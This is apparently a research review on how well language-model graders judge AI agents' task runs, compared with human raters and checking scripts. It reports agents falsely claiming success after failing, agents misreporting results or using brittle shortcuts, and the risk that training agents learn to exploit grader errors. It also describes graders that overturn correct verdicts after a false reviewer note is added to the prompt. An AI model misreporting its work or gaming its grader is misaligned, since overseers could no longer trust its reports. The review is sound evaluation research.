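The test could be small, with 30 runs in each group. That would make 120 in total, the number Li and colleagues had their raters score. If the differences between grader and raters have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin would be about 7 points for each group's average difference and 10 points for a comparison between two groups. That is enough to detect a gap of 25 to 32 points. A few extra tasks could require a tool that isn't on the list, to check whether raters and the grader give credit to an agent that admits it can't proceed.

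If the grader overlooks missing calls, the developer can give it a list of the calls each task needs, or have it decide which calls are needed before it reads the run. If the raters penalise every run without calls, the developer should correct their instructions and collect new scores, because tuning the grader to match the old scores would reproduce the mistake. The third pattern is the hardest to notice in an ordinary validation study, because the grader and the raters would agree closely while both being wrong about every agent that was right not to use a tool.

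Splitting the dimension into two scores would prevent much of the confusion. The first would apply to every run and measure whether the agent was right to call a tool or not. The second would apply only to runs with tool calls and measure how well the agent made them. An agent that skipped a necessary call would lose marks on the first score, and one that correctly answered without tools would get full marks on it.

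## Whether agreement on some agents extends to others

Developers usually check a grader on the agents they have and then use it on later agents, sometimes with poor results. The WebVoyager grader agreed with people 85% of the time in 2024 but later passed at least 45% of a newer agent's failed runs, and the BiasInspector grader's large gap on tool use appeared mainly with the agent that had almost no tools. Studies of web and phone agents suggest that if a grader agrees with people on some agents, it will usually agree fairly well on others, but its leniency can change with the agent, the task and the grading model, often by enough to change a ranking.

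### One grader and four web agents

In an early large test, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, using agents built on four models. Six experts labelled the runs. A second expert labelled only the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, and the two labels for success matched 89.3% of the time. The researchers then tested 12 graders on 1,106 of the runs.

The table shows success rates on WebArena according to the experts, a GPT-4o grader and the benchmark's own scripts, with the difference from the experts' rate in brackets.

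| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o grader | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% (+9.0) | 30.8% (−24.3) |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% (+7.7) | 25.6% (−16.7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% (+19.3) | 29.5% (−3.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 27.6% (+5.2) | 18.4% (−4.0) |

The grader overstated the success rates of all four agents, but by 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL and only 7.7 for GPT-4o. As a result, it ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts rated Qwen nine points lower.

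The scripts also wrongly ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, but for a different reason. They understated GPT-4o's score by 16.7 points and Qwen's by only 3.8. One script, for example, required the exact text "Acadia National Park" and would fail an agent that gave the name in a full sentence. Because the grader and the scripts both ranked Qwen first, a developer who used the scripts to double-check the grader's ranking would not have found the error.

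Qwen and GPT-4o each had only 78 runs on WebArena, so the 11.6-point difference between the grader's errors on the two agents has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. WebArena alone therefore doesn't establish that the grader favoured Qwen. But the grader also reversed their order on WorkArena++, a set of longer business tasks. The experts scored GPT-4o at 18.4% and Qwen at 13.8%, while the grader scored them at 11.5% and 14.9%. Over all five benchmarks, the grader ranked the four agents correctly but reduced GPT-4o's lead over Qwen from 9.0 points to 3.6.

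### Precision and error rates on different tasks

None of the 12 graders had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures according to the experts. Lù and colleagues conclude that such graders are not yet reliable enough to measure agents or select training data.

The precision is low partly because the agents rarely succeeded. The experts passed only about 27% of the test runs. With the same error rates, the GPT-4o grader would have had a precision of about 88% if the agents had succeeded 53% of the time.

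The error rates also differed between tasks. The next table compares the GPT-4o grader's results for the same four agents on two benchmarks. The last two rows are calculated from the published precision, recall and success rates.

| Measure | WebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 70% | 63% |
| Failed runs that the grader passed | 24% | 6% |
| Successful runs that the grader failed | 11% | 44% |

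The two precision figures are similar, but the grader was lenient on WebArena and strict on WorkArena++. It passed 13% of the WorkArena++ runs. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity and specificity measured on WebArena would give a success rate of −16%, whereas the experts' figure was 15%.

### When the grader accepts the agent's account

Lù and colleagues found that in some of its mistakes, the GPT-4o grader had accepted an agent's false account of its success. In one case, a user asked the Qwen agent to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the grader accepted this. In a WorkArena++ task, an agent tried several times to filter a list, failed, then wrote that the filter was on. The grader repeated this claim in its reasoning and passed the run.

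This could help explain why a grader's leniency varies by agent. An agent that admits its failures would receive fewer wrong passes than one that reports success every time, even if both failed equally often. Lù and colleagues didn't count these mistakes separately for each agent, so it isn't clear whether they caused Qwen's inflated score.

A developer could test this by removing the agents' reasoning and final messages and grading the runs again. If the grader's errors became more similar across agents, it had probably been relying on what the agents said about their work. Leaving the reasoning out permanently may lower accuracy, though. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports an experiment with phone agents in which adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised one grader's accuracy by 1.7 points and left another's unchanged.

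### Thirty graders on the same phone runs

The same paper introduced MobileJudgeBench, a collection of 931 human-labelled runs by four agents on six phone benchmarks. The researchers made 30 graders by combining five models with six grading methods, each consisting of a prompt and a way of presenting the run. The graders' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Excluding the two weakest methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method explained 11%.

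The next table shows the results when they changed only the model and kept a method adapted from Lù and colleagues. The human raters passed 52.8% of the runs. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Grading model | Accuracy | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 13% | 8% | 55% |
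| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2% | 13% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-4.6V | 86.1% | 23% | 6% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.9% | 27% | 5% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8% | 9% | 25% | 44% |

Replacing Qwen with GPT-5-mini would lower accuracy by only two points but cut the reported success rate from 63% to 44%. A developer who made this change between two tests might conclude that the agents had become much worse.

The researchers also looked at runs on which at least four of the five existing methods gave the wrong verdict. With GPT-5-mini as the grading model, there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were successes marked as failures. The most common cause was that the grader relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen, there were 78 such runs, and 71 of them were failures marked as successes. Qwen often overlooked a condition, such as that a car park had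 to be the nearest one, or accepted a partly finished task.

How strict GPT-5-mini is depends on the method. The method in the table shows it only the last screenshot, along with a list of what is on the screen and a summary of the steps. The researchers' simpler method shows it up to 48 screenshots from the whole run, and with that method GPT-5-mini wrongly failed only 5% of the successful runs. Figures for agreement with human raters therefore apply to a particular combination of model, prompt and evidence.

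### Effects on rankings

To measure the effect on rankings, MobileJudgeBench counted each agent on each benchmark as a separate entry and ranked the 24 entries by human success rate and by each grader's success rate. The most accurate grader's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, but across the 30 graders an entry could move by up to 13 places. Some large moves require only small changes in success rate, because seven entries had human success rates between 49% and 54%.

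Accuracy predicted how well a grader ranked the entries (rank correlation 0.89), as did F1 (0.90). Precision alone had no predictive value (0.00). Two graders with nearly the same accuracy show how this can happen:

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench method with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 73.3% | 98.2% | 0.92 |
| AndroidArena method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 91.1% | 66.9% | 0.69 |

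The first grader overstated the overall success rate by about 18 points, but evenly enough to keep most entries in order. The second was usually right when it passed a run, but it failed a third of the successful runs, and these errors affected some entries much more than others.

These results have two limits. Human raters put the entries' success rates between 14% and 89%, and ranking such different entries is easier than ranking close competitors. Accuracy and ranking errors also came from the same runs, so the correlations don't show that accuracy on some agents predicts how well a grader will rank others. A more direct test would measure each grader's accuracy on three of the agents and then its error on the fourth agent's success rate.

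### A check repeated on two more agents

*iOSWorld* first compared its grader, GPT-5.4 Mini, with human raters on 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, then added 32 runs from each of two other agents. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published agreement rates.

| Agent | Runs | Raters passed | Grader passed | Agreement | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 128 | 40.6% | 39.1% | 89% | 0.77 (0.66–0.88) |
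| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 46.9% | 40.6% | 75% | 0.49 (0.19–0.80) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32 | 40.6% | 34.4% | 81% | 0.60 (0.31–0.89) |

The paper gives the raters' pass rate for Opus as 35.2%, but its counts of wrong passes and wrong failures imply the 40.6% in the table.

The grader agreed with raters on 78% of the 64 new runs, 11 points less than for Opus. The 95% margin on this difference is also about 11 points, so the results are compatible with the researchers' conclusion that the grader generalises beyond Opus, but also with a substantial fall in agreement.

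Differences between raters could account for some of the fall in agreement. Four people each rated a share of the original runs, and the grader's kappa ranged from 0.64 with one rater to 0.92 with another, on the same agent. Each new run was rated by one person, without the calibration used for the original set. A better comparison would mix runs from all three agents and have the same people rate them without knowing which agent produced each one.

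The researchers also had five other models grade the 128 Opus runs. Four of them reached a kappa of 0.67 to 0.79. The fifth, the full-size GPT-5.4, reached only 0.51 because it failed 27 of the 52 runs that the raters had passed. Using it instead of GPT-5.4 Mini would have lowered Opus's reported success rate from 39.1% to 20.3%.

GPT-5.4 Mini's errors also varied with the kind of task. All three of its wrong passes were on tasks that used one app, and all five of its wrong failures were on tasks that used several. If the type of error were unrelated to the number of apps, eight errors would split this cleanly only about once in 56 times. The pattern is suggestive, but other patterns could have turned up in such a small set.

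### Whether graders favour their own model

A grader might also be more lenient with an agent built on the same model, but the phone and web studies show no sign of this. In *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 Mini graded agents built on GPT-5.4 and on GPT-5.4 Mini itself. When Gemini 3 Flash graded a set of the same runs, it passed more of them in all four comparisons, by an average of 3.0 points. GPT-5.4 Mini was also stricter than the human raters on runs by the agent built on GPT-5.4 Mini. In Lù and colleagues' WebArena results, the GPT-4o grader overstated the GPT-4o agent's success less than it overstated that of the Claude or Qwen agents.

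These graders only had to decide whether a task was complete. Choosing between two pieces of finished work leaves more room for taste, so developers who use a model to compare its own work with someone else's should check for this bias separately.

### A false note in the grader's prompt

Graders that can inspect the environment should be harder to mislead, because they can check an agent's claims. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether such graders stick to their findings. They gave four models tools to run code, query databases and inspect files, and had them grade about 980 runs from five sets of tasks.

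Each model graded each run three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a note to the prompt, claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Each model graded the run three more times. Automatic tests, rather than human raters, supplied the correct verdicts.

The table shows how often the note changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, pooled over the five sets. The last column shows each model's overall accuracy if it received a false note on every run it had judged correctly and no note on the others.

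| Grading model | Correct verdicts that changed | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Opus was the most accurate grader without notes and the least accurate with them, so a developer who tested all four without notes would have picked the one that false notes affected most. Some verdicts might have changed on a second attempt even without a note, so the note's own effect is probably a little smaller than these figures. Even a much weaker note, a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run, changed 8% of correct verdicts.

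The tools often worked as intended, but the grader then gave a verdict that contradicted what it had found. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The grader confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements, then failed the run because the expert had failed it. In 67–75% of the wrong changes by the two Claude models, the grader investigated, reached the right conclusion and then followed the note instead. A panel of three models classified the changes, and Opus itself was on the panel and broke ties. Three people who labelled 97 of the changes put a similar share, 73%, in this category.

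A one-line instruction not to trust earlier reviews cut Sonnet's wrong changes by about 70%, but it also led to 60% fewer cases in which a note prompted Sonnet to correct a mistake.

Real prompts can easily contain such notes. A developer might use a cheap model to screen runs and pass its verdict to a stronger grader, or include a reviewer's comments. A validation study that used prompts without them wouldn't show how the grader behaves in that system. An agent's claim of success may affect the grader similarly, although Brown and colleagues didn't test that directly. In a related experiment with Sonnet, a note had a little over half as much effect in the record of the run as in the grader's instructions.

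### Effects on training

MobileJudgeBench also tested whether a more accurate grader trains a better agent. It trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with GRPO on easy tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, using four sources of reward: the benchmark's own checking scripts, and the paper's simple grading method with each of three models. The scripts also measured the trained agents' success.

| Source of reward | Accuracy on human-labelled runs | Best success rate on easy tasks | Final success rate on all tasks |
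|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 25.9% |

Agents trained on more accurate rewards performed better, but the evidence is weaker than that ranking suggests. The agent trained on the scripts had an advantage because the same scripts decided its final score. The reported computing time also appears to cover only one training run for each source of reward, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. Each success rate on the easy tasks comes from about 183 attempts, so the margin of error on the difference between two agents is around 10 percentage points. All three agents trained on graders' scores are within that margin of one another.

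GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different errors. When GPT-5.2 passed a run, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. At its best, the agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts scored 2.7 points higher on easy tasks than the agent trained on Qwen's, which would fit the idea that wrong passes do more harm in training than wrong failures. But the two agents tied on the full set at the end of training, and the researchers call the comparison only suggestive.

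The accuracy figures come from runs by the benchmark's original four agents. The paper doesn't report how accurate the graders were on runs by the agent in training. A developer would need those figures to tell whether the agent was learning to exploit the graders' mistakes.

### When to repeat the human check

A new agent needs new human labels, because it may fail, or describe its failures, in ways that the grader handles differently. If the grader and raters disagree on about 15% of runs, labelling 100 runs per agent gives a margin of about 8 points on the grader's error in one agent's success rate, and about 11 points on the difference between two agents' errors. That is enough to detect a 19-point overstatement like Qwen's, but not to settle a close ranking. New labels are less urgent after a minor update to an agent than after a switch to a different underlying model or set of tools,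 but in both cases a developer should label some runs before publishing a small lead.

New kinds of tasks also need new human labels, even when the agents stay the same. The GPT-4o grader was lenient on WebArena but strict on WorkArena++, and that shift was larger than most of the differences in how it graded individual agents. A developer who adds longer tasks to a benchmark should therefore measure the grader's error rates on them separately.

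A change to the grading model, its prompt or the evidence it receives takes less work to check. The developer can have the new grader score runs that people have already labelled, as *iOSWorld* did with five other models. This needs no new human work unless the change also lets the grader score new kinds of run. The developer can also use these runs to test whether misleading notes affect the grader, by adding a false verdict to each prompt and counting how many of the grader's verdicts change. Even a newer or larger model from the same company needs this check, as GPT-5.4's results show.

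A grader whose scores serve as a training reward needs repeated checks, because the agent keeps changing and training reinforces behavior that the grader mistakenly rewards. People should rate new runs as training continues, particularly ones that received high rewards.

Between human checks, a developer can have a second grader from a different company score the same runs. If the success rates they report differ by 3 points on the old agent and 15 on the new one, at least one grader is grading the new agent differently, and people should look at the runs on which the graders disagree. A steady difference is less informative, because both graders may have become more lenient by the same amount.

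## Whether human ratings are the right reference

New human labels show how a grader treats a new agent only if the labels are right, and researchers disagree about whether people are the best source of correct labels. Sun and colleagues treat careful human verdicts as the truth, partly because a hand-written script covers only one task and can itself be wrong. Verma and colleagues prefer a program because people couldn't have labelled the 321,648 cases in their study, and another language model would have raised the same doubts about reliability as the graders they were testing.

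A grading program can fail valid solutions that its author didn't foresee, and it can miss problems outside the state it checks. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents from their full trajectories, points out that an agent can pass a test while using a brittle shortcut or misreporting its result. People can recognise both the unforeseen solution and the shortcut, but they are slow and overlook details.

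### Grading tool calls against a program

AgentJudgeBench, the benchmark by Verma and colleagues, has 3,808 synthetic records from 15 business fields, such as IT support and contract management. Each record has a user's request, 8 to 19 available tools and a reference sequence of tool calls. The researchers wrote three versions of each request, from easy to hard. The harder versions have vaguer wording but the same reference sequence. Five models planned the calls. Six models then graded the plans, once with the reference sequence in the prompt and once without it. GPT-5.4 was both a planner and a grader, so it graded its own plans as well as those of the other four planners.

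The graders gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 for tool selection, parameters, order and coverage. If p is the program's score and g is the grader's, their agreement on one score is:

agreement = 1 − |p − g|

The benchmark averages this over the four scores and all the records. Agreement fell as the requests became harder, about 1.5 times faster without the reference than with it. Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without the reference, agreement was between 77% and 82% for all six graders, whatever their size. They see this as a ceiling set mainly by task difficulty.

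The band fits the averages better than the individual results. The graders' agreement averaged between 77.9% and 79.7% across the five planning models, but it varied much more between individual models. The table shows the results for hard requests without the reference.

| Planning model | Program's average score | Six graders' agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
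| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

The middle column also shows the agreement a grader would reach by giving every plan full marks, because 1 − |p − 1| = p. On Llama 3.3 70B's plans, it would do about as well as the best of the six graders. Over all five planning models, it would average 75.5%, only two to four points below the real graders. The band therefore mostly reflects how often the plans matched the reference rather than how well the graders found mistakes.

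GPT-5.4's low score also raises doubt about the program. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored higher even on easy requests (89.3% against 82.0%). The program would count a valid plan as an error if it differed from the reference, and perhaps GPT-5.4 made more plans of this kind.

Seeing the reference raised some graders' agreement and lowered others'. QwQ-32B had the highest agreement when shown the reference, 88.8% over all the records, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 87.9%. But the reference lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B's plans, the researchers gave graders a reference from a different record. Gemini's agreement on medium and hard requests was the same as with the right reference, so having a reference seems to have affected its grading more than the reference's content did.

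### People check the program

To validate the program, Verma and colleagues had people review its scores on 120 hard records. One annotator per record saw the program's four scores and agreed or disagreed with each, giving a short reason. The annotators accepted 445 of the 480 scores, or 92.7%.

| Score | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 92.5% |
| Parameters | 82.5% |
| Order | 97.5% |
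| Coverage | 98.3% |

In about 16 of the 21 disagreements over parameters, the agent had included a parameter that the tool accepts but the reference leaves out. The program deducted marks for this, but the annotators did not. In some of the disagreements over tool selection, the agent had used a different tool that did the same job.

Because the annotators saw the scores first, 92.7% is probably higher than blind agreement would be. The order scores give a reason to doubt the figure. In one record, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual. The reference calls check the time of the purchase, then the amount, then combine the two results. The agent checked the amount first, which works equally well, but the program compares calls position by position and gave it 0.33 for order, while QwQ-32B gave it 1. If such cases were common in the sample, annotators scoring blind would probably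 have rejected more than three of the 120 order scores.

### How the reference changes the choice of grader

Verma and colleagues also compared the graders' verdicts with the annotators' verdicts on the same 120 records. The graders' prompts included the reference sequence.

| Grader | Agreement with the program | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% | 79.4% |
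| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.1% | 74.5% |

QwQ-32B ranks first by the program's scores but third by people's scores (fourth according to the paper's text). GPT-OSS-120B ranks second by the program's scores and first by people's, so Verma and colleagues recommend it to developers who care most about agreement with people.

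The second column can't be right as described, though. It is supposed to use the program's scores except for the 35 that annotators rejected. Changing 35 of 480 scores can move a grader's agreement by at most 35/480, or 7.3 percentage points, but four of the six graders differ by more than that between the two columns. The annotators also only agreed or disagreed with the program's scores, so it isn't clear where the corrected scores came from. The ranking based on human ratings needs to be recalculated before anyone relies on it.

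A developer should still choose the reference before choosing the grader. If other software depends on an exact sequence of calls, the program's strictness is appropriate. If any plan that works is acceptable, human ratings are a better reference. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasonable first candidate in either case, because it was within a point of QwQ-32B on the program's scores. These results offer little help to developers who have no reference sequence to put in the prompt, because without one the graders' averages on hard requests were less than two points apart.

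### Successes that scripts reject

Scripts that check the state of a computer can also reject valid work. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark with a checking script for each task. Two specialists reviewed the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the scripts had marked as failures. One found 37 successes and the other found 35, with 34 in common. Where the two disagreed, the researchers kept the script's verdict.

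The scripts had put Claude's success rate at 55.9%. Adding the 34 successes raises it to about 65%, so roughly one in five of the runs that the scripts marked as failures had succeeded. In one case, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few other spellings, such as "Mount Hua.jpg". A separate manual check of the runs that the scripts had passed found no mistakes. Dong and colleagues found a lower error rate, 14.0%, in their own sample of OSWorld failures.

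These errors make graders look worse than they are. Cui and colleagues built VAGEN, an agentic grader that can inspect the computer after a run. It agreed with the scripts on 83.1% of Claude's runs and with the corrected labels on 92.9%. Its published precision and recall imply that it passed about 50 runs that the scripts had marked as failures, but only about 15 that were failures under the corrected labels. Most of its apparent leniency therefore came from errors in the scripts. The other seven graders in the study also scored higher against the corrected labels, but the ranking of all eight stayed the same, so a developer using the wrong labels would have underestimated the graders but still identified the best one.

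Script errors may also explain part of a result in *OSReward*. Even the best graders disagreed with existing benchmarks' scripts on roughly a quarter of desktop runs, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to lenient grading. They acknowledge that the scripts are imperfect, so the graders' true accuracy is probably higher than their agreement with the scripts suggests.

A weakness of the correction by Cui and colleagues is that the two specialists reviewed only runs the scripts had failed, so they were looking for successes the scripts had missed. A fairer test would have mixed in runs the scripts had passed, without telling the specialists which were which.

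### Failures that people pass

People also make the opposite mistake, labelling failed runs as successes. Rosset and colleagues had one expert review 30 runs that human annotators had labelled successes in AgentRewardBench, the collection by Lù and colleagues. The expert rejected eight. In one of these, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened a mattress listing that showed a phone screenshot.

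The expert found that 8 of the 30 runs the annotators had passed, or 27%, should have failed. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but it is the share of passes that were wrong, since the expert reviewed no runs that the annotators had failed. With 30 runs, the 95% interval is about 14% to 44%. The expert also applied Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines, so some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight by the annotators.

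If the expert was right about all eight, a perfect grader would fail 27% of these runs. The benchmark would count every one of those verdicts as an error, so better graders would seem too harsh.

One of the outside raters in Rosset and colleagues' main study described how such mistakes happen. An agent had listed the services available at several UPS pick-up points. The rater relied on general knowledge and gave credit because the services sounded normal for UPS, but found on rechecking that none appeared in any screenshot.

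### Three raters and a senior review

The labelling procedure in *OSReward* reduces both kinds of human error. Before any agent ran, annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, and colleagues screened out those that were ambiguous or impossible, leaving about 800. After the agents ran, an automatic filter removed runs spoiled by blocked websites or frozen software.

Three people then rated each remaining run independently, and a unanimous verdict was final. When the raters disagreed, two senior reviewers decided by discussion, and they could discard a run that had quality problems. This work, including a recheck of the hardest runs, took roughly 800 hours.

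For each failure, the raters also recorded the type of error, such as bad planning or misreading the screen. A written reason that points to the decisive step would be more useful to someone checking the verdict later. For example, the short reasons in AgentJudgeBench let Verma and colleagues trace most of the parameter disagreements to a single scoring rule.

Three raters can all miss the same detail, and normally nobody would check a unanimous verdict. Sending a random sample of unanimous runs to the senior reviewers would show how often this happens. If they rechecked 60 and found no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for unanimous verdicts would be about 5%.

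Where scripts exist, they can reduce the work of inspecting runs. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agentic graders, takes its first labels for OSWorld runs from scripts and then has people inspect every run. Inspecting only the runs on which a script and a good grader disagree would take less work. In Cui and colleagues' data, that would be about 61 of Claude's 361 runs, and judging by the published figures, those include nearly all of the 34 successes the scripts missed. This works less well when the script and the grader tend to make the same mistakes.

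### Re-examining disagreements blind

A disagreement between a grader and a rater doesn't show which of them is wrong. Researchers who built the grader may be too quick to excuse it. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of synthetic training data for computer-use agents, people judged 100 runs without seeing the grader's verdicts and agreed with it on 87. The paper attributes most of the other 13 to minor, borderline cases. Reviewers who don't know which side gave which verdict could test that explanation:

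1. Collect the disagreements and mix in a random sample of runs on which the grader and the raters agreed.
2. Give new reviewers the task, the rubric, the full trajectory and any record of the final state, but no verdicts. Ask each reviewer for a verdict and the evidence that decides it.
3. Show the reviewers the two original sets of reasons, labelled A and B in random order. Rewrite both in the same short format first, because a language model's style is easy to recognise.
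4. Ask whether either set points to evidence the reviewer missed, and record any change of verdict separately.
5. Reveal the sources and count how often each side missed evidence, misread it or applied a different rule.

A recheck of the human ratings needs to include runs on which the grader and the raters agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can never lower the grader's measured accuracy. Suppose the grader and the raters agree on 170 of 200 runs, and reviewers side with the grader on 15 of the 30 disagreements. The grader's measured accuracy rises from 85% to 92.5%. But if the grader and the raters were both wrong on 10 of the 170 runs, the grader's true accuracy is 87.5%.

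This procedure could also show why raters in the Universal Verifier study changed 34 outcome judgements after seeing the grader's verdict. New reviewers could judge those runs without seeing the earlier verdicts from the raters or the grader. If they mostly agreed with the raters' revised verdicts, the grader had probably corrected mistakes, but if they mostly agreed with the original ones, the raters had probably deferred to the grader.

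The reviewers should be people, though they won't always agree. Dong and colleagues had two groups of people and two language models blindly review the same 104 recorded failures. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the failures (kappa 0.59), but kappa between people and the models was only 0.19 to 0.32. Runs that still divide the reviewers need a separate label, such as "unclear", so that they don't count against either side.

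### Disagreements about values

Some disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the same facts. In one OSWorld-Verified task, the user asked for Chrome's language to be changed to Korean. The agent changed it with typed commands instead of Chrome's menus, and the grading script marked the run as a failure. The specialists who reviewed the failures count this run as a success. Their judgment is right if the benchmark measures whether users get what they asked for, but not if it measures whether agents can operate menus.

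Reviewers can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by asking what evidence would change each verdict. The disagreement over the Porsche run is about a fact, because a rater who passed the run would change the verdict after noticing the cheaper car. Whether typed commands should count is the other kind of disagreement, since no screenshot can settle it.

Rosset and colleagues give other examples. One is whether an agent asked where NeurIPS 2025 is being held may leave out the second venue in Mexico City. They also assume most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty they hadn't requested. These assumptions are reasonable, but another team could make different ones. Adding more raters trained on the same guidelines would raise agreement but wouldn't show whether users share those assumptions.

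The developer should correct the label when a disagreement is about a fact. If the disagreement is about values, the developer should choose a rule, add it to the rubric, and have the raters and the grader rescore the affected runs. If users want different things, the developer can report the success rate under each rule. For example, Sun and colleagues fail correct answers that the agent didn't verify. That rule suits a developer who wants to discourage guessing, but a user who only needed the answer might call the run a success. A grader that passes such a run may have interpreted it correctly, in which case more screenshots would not change the score.
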